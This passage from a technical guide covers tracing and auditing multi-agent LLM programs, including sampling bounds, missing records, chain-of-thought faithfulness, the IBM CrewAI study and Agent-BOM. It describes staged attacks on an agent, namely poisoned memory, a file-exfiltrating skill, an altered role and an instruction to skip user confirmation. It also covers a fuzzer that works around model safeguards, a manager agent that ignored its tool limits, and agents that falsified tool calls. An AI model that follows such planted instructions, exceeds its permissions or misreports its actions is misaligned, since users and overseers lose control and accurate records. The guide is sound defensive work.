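A small bound can still allow many events. At 10,000 runs a day, a bound of 1.5% allows up to 150 refusals a day. The bound also doesn't show what the program does after a refusal. The developer can find that out with one test run in which somebody refuses the email.

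Estimating the share of a branch that does appear takes a different formula:

*n* = *Z*²*p*(1 − *p*) / *E*².

Here *p* is the expected share, *E* is the margin of error, and *Z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To estimate a handoff share of about 75% to within 5 percentage points, the developer needs 289 runs. The 200 runs in the example give a margin of about 6 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. A rare branch needs a small margin for the estimate to be useful, so estimating a share of about 1% to within half a point takes 1,522 runs. The formula is useless for a branch that never appeared, because entering *p* = 0 gives a required sample of zero.

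These calculations apply only to a branch that the developer can name. For paths that nobody has thought of, statisticians use the Good–Turing estimate. The chance that the next run takes a new path is roughly the number of paths seen exactly once, divided by *n*. If 14 of the 200 runs each used a sequence of tools that no other run used, about 7% of future runs should use a new sequence.

The answer depends on what counts as the same path. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, had two models each work through 100 synthetic financial cases three times. Agreement in the results below is the average share of the three runs that gave the most common result, leaving out cases with unusable records:

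| What has to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Sequence of tools | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Sequence of tools, with arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

In one case, Sonnet used the same four tools in the same order and reached the same decision in all three runs. But one run searched for past cases with a different phrase and found none, while the other two found an entry about 50 earlier cases. Comparing only tool names would have missed this difference, but comparing arguments also picks up harmless differences in wording. Since two emails rarely have identical text, comparing arguments would count almost every run of the two-agent program as a new path.

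### When the calculation does not apply

The formulas assume that the recorded runs are independent and resemble the future runs the developer cares about. Test runs often violate both assumptions.

Suppose the 200 runs were 10 different requests, each repeated 20 times. If the request alone determined whether a branch occurred, the developer would have only 10 independent observations, and the upper bound would be 26% instead of 1.5%. The appropriate bound is usually somewhere between the two. In Khatchadourian's test, repeating a case usually led to the same decision, so repeats added little evidence about decisions but more about tool paths, which varied more. A developer can therefore learn more about rare decisions by running different requests than by repeating the same ones.

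The example program's runs are also dependent because they all share one session, so an odd search result in the first run can affect the next 199. Giving each test run a fresh session makes the runs independent, but the test then misses behaviour that appears only after the session has filled up. The developer can test that behaviour separately by starting several independent runs from copies of a full session.

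A change of model also invalidates the calculation. If the provider switched `gpt-4o` to another version after run 120, only the last 80 runs are evidence about the current agent, and the bound from those runs is 3.7%. Such a switch is visible in the trace's model version, but other changes may not be. Khatchadourian notes that identical recorded settings do not prove that the provider's computation was identical.

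The bound also doesn't apply to a hostile user, who chooses requests because they trigger the rare branch. An instruction on a web page might make OpsAgent write to a stranger every time, although no ordinary request does. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and a branch that occurs in 1.5% of runs has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 200 attempts. To guard against attackers, the developer needs tests designed to cause the bad action, or a rule outside the model that blocks it.

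### Events that the recorder missed

The upper bound also assumes that every run left a usable trace. If the 200 traces came from 210 runs, the ten runs without traces could all have contained a refusal. Those refusals alone would make the refusal rate 4.8% in the recorded period.

Missing runs are often unusual ones. Khatchadourian also ran 1,080 simulated banking conversations, of which 47 had no usable outcome. In one part of the experiment, requests that exceeded a size limit caused 18 of the 21 unknown outcomes, so the missing conversations were mostly those with the largest requests. Counting only complete traces would have made the conversations look more typical than they were.

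A trace can also miss single events in a run that it otherwise records well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that creates a support ticket. The program records that it sent the request, the ticket service creates ticket 8421, and the program crashes before it saves the result. The trace then contains only an unfinished call, even though the ticket exists.

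Comparing traces with each other does not reveal such losses if the recorder makes the same mistake every time. Khatchadourian tested this with 48 runs of two small models on arithmetic tasks, deleting either the first tool call or all tool calls from copies of the records. He then applied four checks:

| Check | Damaged records flagged, for either kind of deletion |
|---|---|
| Do repeated runs agree? | 0 of 48 |
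| Does the record have a valid format? | 0 of 48 |
| Does it contain every tool that the task requires? | 24 of 48 |
| Does it match the list kept by the dispatcher, the component that runs the calls? | 48 of 48 |

The third check missed the other 24 because their tool calls were optional. The fourth check raised no false alarms on the undamaged records. But the dispatcher and the recorder ran in the same process, so a failure that affected both would have gone undetected. An outside effect that neither recorded would also have gone undetected.

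A developer therefore needs a count from a system that does not depend on the recorder. For the two-agent program, the following are available or easy to set up:

| Spans in the traces | Independent count |
|---|---|
| Whole runs | Requests received by the website or app in front of the agent |
| Model calls | The provider's usage report, or the log of a gateway that all model traffic has to pass through |
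| Web searches | The search company's usage report |
| Sent emails | The mail server's log |
| Approvals | The list of decisions in the system where people approve emails |

In the invented case, suppose each of the 150 runs with a handoff made four model calls, as on Tuesday, and each of the other 50 made two. The traces then contain 700 model calls. If the provider's report for the same period lists 712, twelve calls have no span of their own. They may be automatic retries that the recorder merged into one span, calls from a lost trace, or calls from another program using the same key. Giving the agent its own key rules out the last explanation.

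Equal totals don't show that the records are complete, because one lost span and one duplicate cancel out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an agent that seems to have sent a payment instruction twice. The tool may have run twice, or one run may have produced two records. An identifier from the outside system shows which happened. For example, if two spans for sending an email both contain mail server message 8812, they record the same email. If the second contains message 8813, the agent sent two emails. The developer should therefore match individual events as well as totals, and investigate every event that appears only in the spans or only in the outside system's records.

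Matching token counts takes more care. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the company's developer manual, warns that the number of output tokens billed does not match the number visible in a response, because customers also pay for reasoning they can't see. The developer should compare the bill with the token counts the provider returned, not with the length of the recorded text. Some runs may still remain unreconciled, as Khatchadourian had usable cost records for 1,047 of the 1,080 banking conversations.

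Two incomplete logs can also be used to estimate what both missed. Suppose the traces contain 90 web requests, a gateway's log contains 80, and 72 appear in both. The gateway logged 72 of the 90 traced requests, or 80%. If it logged the same share of all requests, its 80 entries imply a total of 80 / 0.8 = 100. Together, the traces and the log contain 98 distinct requests, so about two are missing from both. This estimate assumes that the two records fail for unrelated reasons. If the same crash stops both, the number of requests missing from both is higher than estimated.

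Such pairs of logs are still rare in research. Wang, Sun and colleagues surveyed log analysis and found that most recorders work inside the agent's own software, and that only a few studies also observe the agent from outside.

### Causes that the record does not contain

A trace can contain every event and still lack the reason for one of them, sometimes because nobody recorded it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient or which policy allowed the message. A developer can fix this by adding fields for the request and the policy.

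The model's reasons are harder to record. Many recent models write a chain of thought, working through the problem in text before they act, though `gpt-4o`, the model in the example, has no such separate step. Providers often withhold this text. According to Anthropic, no setting returns the raw reasoning of its Claude models. Newer Claude models return an empty reasoning block by default, and developers who ask for the text get a summary written by a different model. An empty block in a trace therefore means that the model reasoned but the provider withheld the text. If a response has no reasoning block at all, the model may have skipped this step.

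Even the full text may not describe what produced the action. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that led to the output. In April 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. According to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

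These percentages may make the reasoning look less faithful than it was. Exame also reports a reply by Zaman and Srivastava, who showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, other measures rated as faithful more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test. But an analyst who searched such reasoning for mentions of a malicious web page would still find no sign of the page's influence.

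A more direct approach is to look inside the model. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of two small open models to predict whether the model would call a tool. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Before the model had written any reasoning, the classifier scored above 0.9 in all four tests, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

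They then pushed the activations towards or away from a tool call. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. The model declined without the push, but with it, the model wrote reasoning that led it to set the volume to 100. With reasoning switched on and the push at its strongest, the decision reversed in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the test and the direction, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

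This shows that a model can write a plausible justification for a choice that something else caused. It is weaker evidence that models normally decide first and reason afterwards. The decision may be predictable early because the request makes the right choice obvious. Esakkiraja and colleagues also kept pushing while the model wrote its reasoning, so the push could have affected the decision by changing the reasoning. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) found a different pattern for needless tool calls in Qwen3-4B, one of the same two models. A classifier's average precision in predicting these calls rose from 0.083 before the reasoning to 0.676 at its end, which suggests that this mistake forms while the model reasons.

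Reasoning in the newest models may be a worse guide. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more capable, although the study behind this expectation used imperfect proxies. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's finding that many properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

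### Testing whether the reasoning mattered

*Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes a test similar to the replays in the previous section. The tester replaces one reasoning step with a contradictory one, lets the agent continue, and checks whether the answer changes. If ResearchAgent ran on a reasoning model and wrote "Alice needs to be notified", the tester could change this to "Alice already knows". If the agent still handed over to OpsAgent just as often, the sentence probably had little to do with the handoff. *Why2Speak* (2026) also compares complete reasoning with truncated reasoning and with neutral filler, to check whether the content matters or only the presence of some text.

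Editing the text can exaggerate its importance, because the model may react to the edit itself. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared it with a stricter test on chains of made-up facts. They left the words alone and replaced the activations at a stated step with those from a run in which that step had a different result. A step counted as carrying the answer only if the answer changed to the one that the new result implied:

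| Model | Steps that carried the answer, by editing text | By replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.6% | 54.8% |

For the smaller model, the stricter figure fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step problems. So most of the stated steps mattered in these tasks. But both models are small, and looking up invented facts is simpler than what most agents do.

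Training also changes how much a model's reasoning affects its actions. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) inserted a plausible but wrong argument before a model chose between two actions in a text game. The original model followed the argument in 81.75% of 400 cases, while a version trained to judge actions critically did so in 28.25%. A developer therefore has to test the same model that the agent uses.

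Written reasons can mislead a reviewer too. Khatchadourian gave an automated judge requests to grant a referral offer that had already expired. The judge approved 18 of 20 when it saw the agent's written rationale and one of 20 when it didn't. All the requests came from one task, and removing the rationale also shortened the input, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. A reviewer can easily reduce the risk by checking an action against the rules and the tool results before reading the agent's explanation.

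A developer often can't edit the reasoning of a model that runs on a provider's servers. When Anthropic's interface omits the reasoning, it restores the original from an encrypted copy and ignores any text the developer puts in its place. The developer can still change the model's input. If a web page may have caused a strange email, the developer can test this by replaying the run several times with the page and several times without it, then comparing how often the email appears.

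## Comparing the recovered topology with the recorded runs

The recovered topology of the two-agent program contains the connections that its code permits, and the 200 invented runs contain those its agents used. Comparing the two can expose errors in either. For example, if a trace contains a call to a tool missing from the recovered topology, the code analysis missed something or the record is wrong.

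### The procedure

The comparison takes four steps:

1. Keep only the traces from the version of the code that the analyser read. The commit recorded on each span identifies it.
2. Match the names in the code to the names in the spans.
3. Turn the spans into a graph, the observed topology.
4. Sort the connections into those that appear in both graphs, only in the code, or only in the runs.

Matching names takes care, because the code and the recorder can use different names for one thing or the same name for two things:

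| Component | In the code | In the spans |
|---|---|---|
| OpsAgent | The variable `ops_agent`, with the name "OpsAgent" | `OpsAgent` |
| Handoff | `handoff(ops_agent)` | A handoff span, or a call to a tool whose name starts with `transfer_to_` |
| Model | `gpt-4o` | `gpt-4o` and a dated version |
| Email tool | The variable `send_email`, which holds the whole mail server | `send_email`, one tool on that server |

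The last row can hide a new tool. AgentFlow's graph has a single node for the mail server, so a developer who matched every call to the server with that node would count a call to `delete_attachment` as expected. Before matching calls, the developer should replace that node with one node per tool, using the tool list saved at the time of the analysis.

The spans then supply the connections. An `execute_tool` span connects a tool to the agent whose model requested it, and a handoff span connects two agents. If an approval span has the same call identifier as a tool span, the connection runs through the approval rule. The session has no span in these traces, but the developer can look for messages from one run in the first prompt of the next. It helps to store how many runs used each connection and the identifier of one such run.

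### What each group may mean

If a connection appears in both graphs, it exists and the agents use it, though they may use it badly. OpsAgent's connection to `send_email` would appear in both even if every email went to the wrong Alice. The developer should also check that each email has an approval span before it, since a single email without one would contradict the rule in the code.

A connection that appears in the code but not in the recorded runs may be rarely used, or it may be impossible in practice because two conditions contradict each other. The recorder may also have missed it, which a count kept separately from the recorder can reveal. If the agent never calls a tool in months of ordinary use, the developer can consider removing the tool, because an attacker might still get the agent to use it.

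Connections that appear only in the runs deserve attention first, since one genuine case proves that the recovered topology is incomplete. There are five likely explanations, roughly in order of how easy they are to check:

1. The code and the spans use different names for the same thing.
2. The run came from another version of the program.
3. The program loaded a tool, prompt or agent while running.
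4. The framework creates the connection through a rule that the analyser does not know.
5. The record is false, for example because the recorder assigned a call to the wrong agent.

### Six runs with a new tool

Suppose that the developer records six more runs, for a total of 206. In each of the six, OpsAgent sends the email and then calls `delete_attachment`, and a person approves both calls. The comparison gives this result:

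| Connection | Permitted in the code | Runs that used it |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchAgent → `web_search` | Yes | 206 |
| ResearchAgent → OpsAgent | Yes | 156 |
| OpsAgent → approval → `send_email` | Yes | 156 |
| Approval → refusal | Yes | 0 |
| Mail server's reply → later search query | Yes | 0 |
| OpsAgent → approval → `delete_attachment` | No | 6 |

The developer had to add the refusal by hand because AgentFlow's graph has no edge for it. The row below the refusal is a route made of several connections. Each connection appears in the runs, since the session carries the mail server's reply into the next run's prompt, but no search query contains text from a reply. Checking the connections one at a time would have wrongly suggested that the whole route had occurred in the recorded runs.

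The developer finds no error in the names or the commit for the deletion calls, so they request the mail server's current tool list and find `delete_attachment` on it. Saved copies of the list show that the operator added the tool just before run 201. OpsAgent has used it in every run since, so the share of 6 in 206 runs (about 3%) is a poor guide to future use.

The developer can now permit only `send_email` in the source, or add the new tool to the recovered topology and search again. If deletion counts as sensitive, the search for prompt-to-tool paths returns four results instead of two, because both agents' instructions can influence the deletion as well as the email.

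A developer who read 20 of the 206 traces, chosen at random, would have had a 54% chance of seeing none of the six.

### IBM's calculator study

Fournier, Limonad and David, in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, a workshop paper that the three IBM researchers presented in October 2025, describe a similar surprise. They built a calculator with CrewAI, a framework in which a "crew" of agents works through a list of tasks. It has three agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B:

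- The Decomposer breaks a formula into steps.
- The Calculator has five tools, one for each basic operation and one for evaluating parentheses.
- The Project Manager delegates work to the other two. Its instructions forbid it to call tools, and the developers assigned it none.

The researchers ran the program 290 times on the formula 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5, which needs each basic operation once. They analysed the results with process mining, a set of methods for reconstructing a process from time-stamped records. Their program extracted every tool call from the trajectories and put it in one table, the event log. With invented times, part of one run might look like this:

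| Run | Time | Agent and tool |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 10:02:05 | Calculator, multiplication |
| 17 | 10:02:09 | Calculator, division |
| 17 | 10:02:14 | Project Manager, addition |
| 17 | 10:02:18 | Project Manager, subtraction |

In an earlier preprint, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) describe grouping the events by agent instead of by run. Anyone repeating the study should follow the published version, because grouping by agent would mix events from different runs.

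The researchers drew two diagrams from the log. They made the first through process discovery, using an algorithm called the Heuristics Miner, and it shows the order of the calls and how often each order occurs. They made the second through causal discovery, which uses the times of the calls to infer which calls depend on which others, and it marks where runs split into branches. This inference is weaker than a replay test because nobody changed a step to see what would follow.

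The diagrams showed that in most runs the Project Manager unexpectedly did arithmetic itself instead of delegating it. They also showed that the Calculator sometimes called the parentheses tool, although the formula has no parentheses. According to the logs, the model had added parentheses around parts of the formula on its own.

A simple comparison of agent–tool pairs would have caught the manager's calls, since the developers had assigned the manager no tools. The comparison would have missed the parentheses, because the Calculator may use that tool. Process discovery helped in that case by showing the call as a rare branch that someone could investigate.

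### Matching a branch to the specification

Fournier and colleagues divide branches into decision points, which the developer's instructions call for, and variation points, which arise because the model behaves inconsistently. To classify each branch, they had a language model search the program's text for a matching instruction.

The researchers tried this on one branch, where either the Calculator or the Project Manager does the addition after the Calculator divides. Llama 3.3 70B matched the branch to an instruction to multiply first, then divide, add and subtract, which made the branch look intended. But that instruction covers only the order of operations, and the researchers point out that it does not explain why control passes between agents. Their prompt may have encouraged the mistake, because it asked for a statement that was equivalent to the rule, implied it or followed from it,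 and did not mention that there might be no such statement.

The researchers then changed the program twice:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| An explicitly empty tool list for the manager, `tools=[]` | The manager still called some tools |
| Stricter text: the task reserves tools for the Calculator, and the manager's description says it never calculates and has no tools | Only the Calculator called tools |

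The paper also says the first change "eliminated" the manager's breach of responsibility, which contradicts its own result. After the second change, the parentheses tool no longer appears in the diagram either. The paper doesn't give the number of runs after each change, so the manager may still call a tool occasionally.

### Whether the code permitted the manager's calls

The manager may have had the tools from the start. CrewAI's *Hierarchical Process*, the documentation for crews with a manager, says that developers can assign tools to agents or to tasks, but it doesn't say whether the manager receives a task's tools.

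In a reply to Simone's *Tool Best Practice* on CrewAI's user forum, a user who had looked at the framework's code reports that a task without tools of its own inherits its agent's tools. The calculation task in IBM's program is assigned to the Calculator agent and has no tools of its own, so it would have inherited all five of that agent's tools.

Another thread, *Does hierarchical process even work?*, contains a report of the next step, in which a manager received a task along with the assigned agent's full tool list and tried to do the task itself. CrewAI had created that manager automatically, while IBM's researchers defined their own, so the report is suggestive but not conclusive. IBM's program also passes the tools to the crew as a whole, which could be another way for the manager to receive them.

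This would explain why the empty list did not work. The list may have changed nothing, because the manager had no tool list before. In *CrewAI Hierarchical Process*, a user reports that a crew with a manager fails whenever the manager has its own tools and runs normally when it has none.

If this explanation is right, the manager violated its instructions but did only what the code permits, and anyone reading only the manager's tool list would have recovered an incomplete topology. The stricter text would then have made the calls less likely without ruling them out. Switching to CrewAI's default sequential process, which has no manager, would remove the route. A developer can test the explanation by recording the full input of the manager's first model call, which should include the tools the manager can request.

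### How many more runs the study needed

The researchers also estimated whether they had enough runs to judge the branch after division, which 122 of the 290 runs reached. They aimed for 95% confidence:

| Goal | Runs needed at the branch | Further runs at the branch | Further runs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate each path's share to within 5 percentage points | 157 | 35 | About 83 |
| See a path at least once if 1% of runs take it | More than 298 | 176 | 418 |

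Fournier and colleagues considered their margin of error of 5.66 percentage points satisfactory for a simple example. Their figures imply that about 14 of the 122 runs took the rarer path, so its true share could be from about 6% to 17%. This range is narrow enough to establish that both paths are real, but too wide to show whether a small change to the program made the rarer one less common.

All these estimates are for a single formula. A formula with parentheses or 20 operations could produce different branches. The researchers say the method still needs testing on real applications and other frameworks.

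### Agent-BOM: one graph for the code and the runs

In the IBM study, a person had to compare the diagrams with the source code. In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose combining both in one graph, Agent-BOM, which contains much more than the component lists described earlier.

The graph has two layers. The static capability layer contains what exists before a run: agents, code, models, prompts, tools, skills and long-term memories. The runtime semantic layer contains what arises during one: outside input, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and observations. Formally, the graph is

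*B* = (*A*, *V*, *E*, *α*),

where *A* is the set of agents, *V* the nodes of both layers and *E* the directed edges. The function *α* attaches security details to nodes and edges, such as where a text came from and whether a user confirmed an action.

There are 20 types of edge in four families:

| Family | Edge types | Example from the two-agent program |
|---|---|---|
| Structural dependency | `has_prompt`, `uses_model`, `loads_tool`, `loads_skill`, `depends_on` | OpsAgent loads `send_email` |
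| Runtime evolution | `flows_to`, `transitions_to`, `influences`, `acts_on`, `emits` | Search results flow into ResearchAgent's context |
| Cross-layer binding | `reads_from`, `selects`, `invokes`, `writes_to`, `updates` | An action by OpsAgent invokes `send_email` |
| Cross-agent propagation | `sends_to`, `delegates_to`, `responds_to`, `shares_context_with`, `shares_memory_with` | ResearchAgent delegates to OpsAgent |

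The cross-layer edges make it easy to run the comparison from the start of this section as a query. If an agent loads a tool but none of its actions invokes it, the connection appears only in the code, while an invoked tool that the agent never loaded, such as `delete_attachment`, appears only in the runs.

Li and colleagues use the graph mainly to investigate attacks. Each of their audit rules has four parts, which an auditor applies in order:

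1. Find a suspicious node or edge, such as a tool call with dangerous arguments.
2. Trace backwards to the text or component that led to it.
3. Trace forwards to its effects on later decisions, other agents or the outside world.
4. Check whether the path meets the rule's conditions for a violation.

For the deletion calls, an auditor would start at `delete_attachment`, trace back to the text that led OpsAgent's model to request it, and trace forward to the server's reply. Finally, the auditor would check whether that text came from a trusted source and whether the deletion went beyond the user's request.

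Li and colleagues wrote rules for the ten risks in an OWASP list and tested them on OpenClaw, an agent product that can use files, memory, email and other agents. The Agent-BOM plugin builds the static layer from code, configuration files, tool descriptions and skill definitions. It builds the runtime layer from logs and from recording points that Li and colleagues added to OpenClaw.

They staged four attacks, which together covered all ten risks:

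| Attack | What happened | What the audit connected |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory | The agent saved a harmful command as a maintenance rule and ran it later | The original input and the deleted workspace |
| Malicious skill | A supposed weather skill also sent private files to an outside address | The skill's code and the data transfer |
| Altered message | An agent accepted a changed role and passed the wrong task on | The altered message and the next agent's changed goal |
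| False authority | An agent stored another agent's instruction to skip user confirmation, then sent an email without it | The other agent's prompt and the unconfirmed email |

The audit reconstructed all four chains, including those that crossed agents or sessions. This shows that the graph can represent such attacks, but not how many real ones an auditor would find. The researchers knew what had happened in each case and had written rules for exactly these risks. They report no audits of harmless runs, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Even if the four attacks were a random sample, detecting all four would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 47%.

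Agent-BOM also depends on accurate records, because its threat model assumes that nobody can tamper with the recorder. That assumption would have been risky in the Hugging Face incident, where agents falsified some of their tool calls. The reasoning nodes are only as reliable as the model's written reasoning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that missing records lead to incomplete paths and ambiguous verdicts.

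### Using the code to choose tests

The connections that appear only in the code can serve as a list of tests to run. It can take thousands of runs for ordinary requests to trigger a rare connection, but a tester who knows the route from the code can write requests designed to trigger it.

In the two-agent program, the longest unobserved route leads from the mail server's reply to a later search query. It can be tested safely in four steps:

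1. Replace the mail server with a stand-in that includes an unusual word in its reply.
2. Make a request that leads to an email.
3. Using the same session, make a second request that leads to a web search.
4. Look for the unusual word in the search query.

If the word appears, the route is real. The developer could then give the agents separate sessions or remove the server's replies from the stored conversation. If the word doesn't appear, the tester can change the second request and try again.

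Researchers have automated this kind of search for security flaws. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) presents a tool that follows earlier work such as AgentFuzz, from the 2025 USENIX Security conference. ChainFuzzer is a greybox fuzzer, meaning that it tries many variations of an input and uses some knowledge of the program's internals to choose them. It looks for flaws that arise when an agent uses several tools in sequence, and works in three stages:

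1. It reads the tools' source code to find dangerous operations that a tool's input can influence, and identifies sequences of tools that lead to them.
2. It generates prompts that get the agent to use the tools in that sequence.
3. It runs the agent, adjusts the input if the model's safeguards block it, and checks the trace and the tools' visible effects for proof of a flaw.

The first stage ignores any tool that always runs the same command, because the tool's input cannot change the command. The last stage removes paths that do not work in practice. For each flaw it confirms, *ChainFuzzer* outputs the prompt and the trace, so a developer can reproduce the problem and check that a repair works.

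The approach needs the source code of the tools, so it could examine `web_search` but not the tools on somebody else's mail server. It also detects only the harmful effects for which it has a check. A better prompt or a different model may still trigger a path that the approach failed to trigger.

A developer should store the traces of such tests separately from those of ordinary runs. The tester chose the requests to reach rare paths, so mixing the traces would make those paths look more common than they are.
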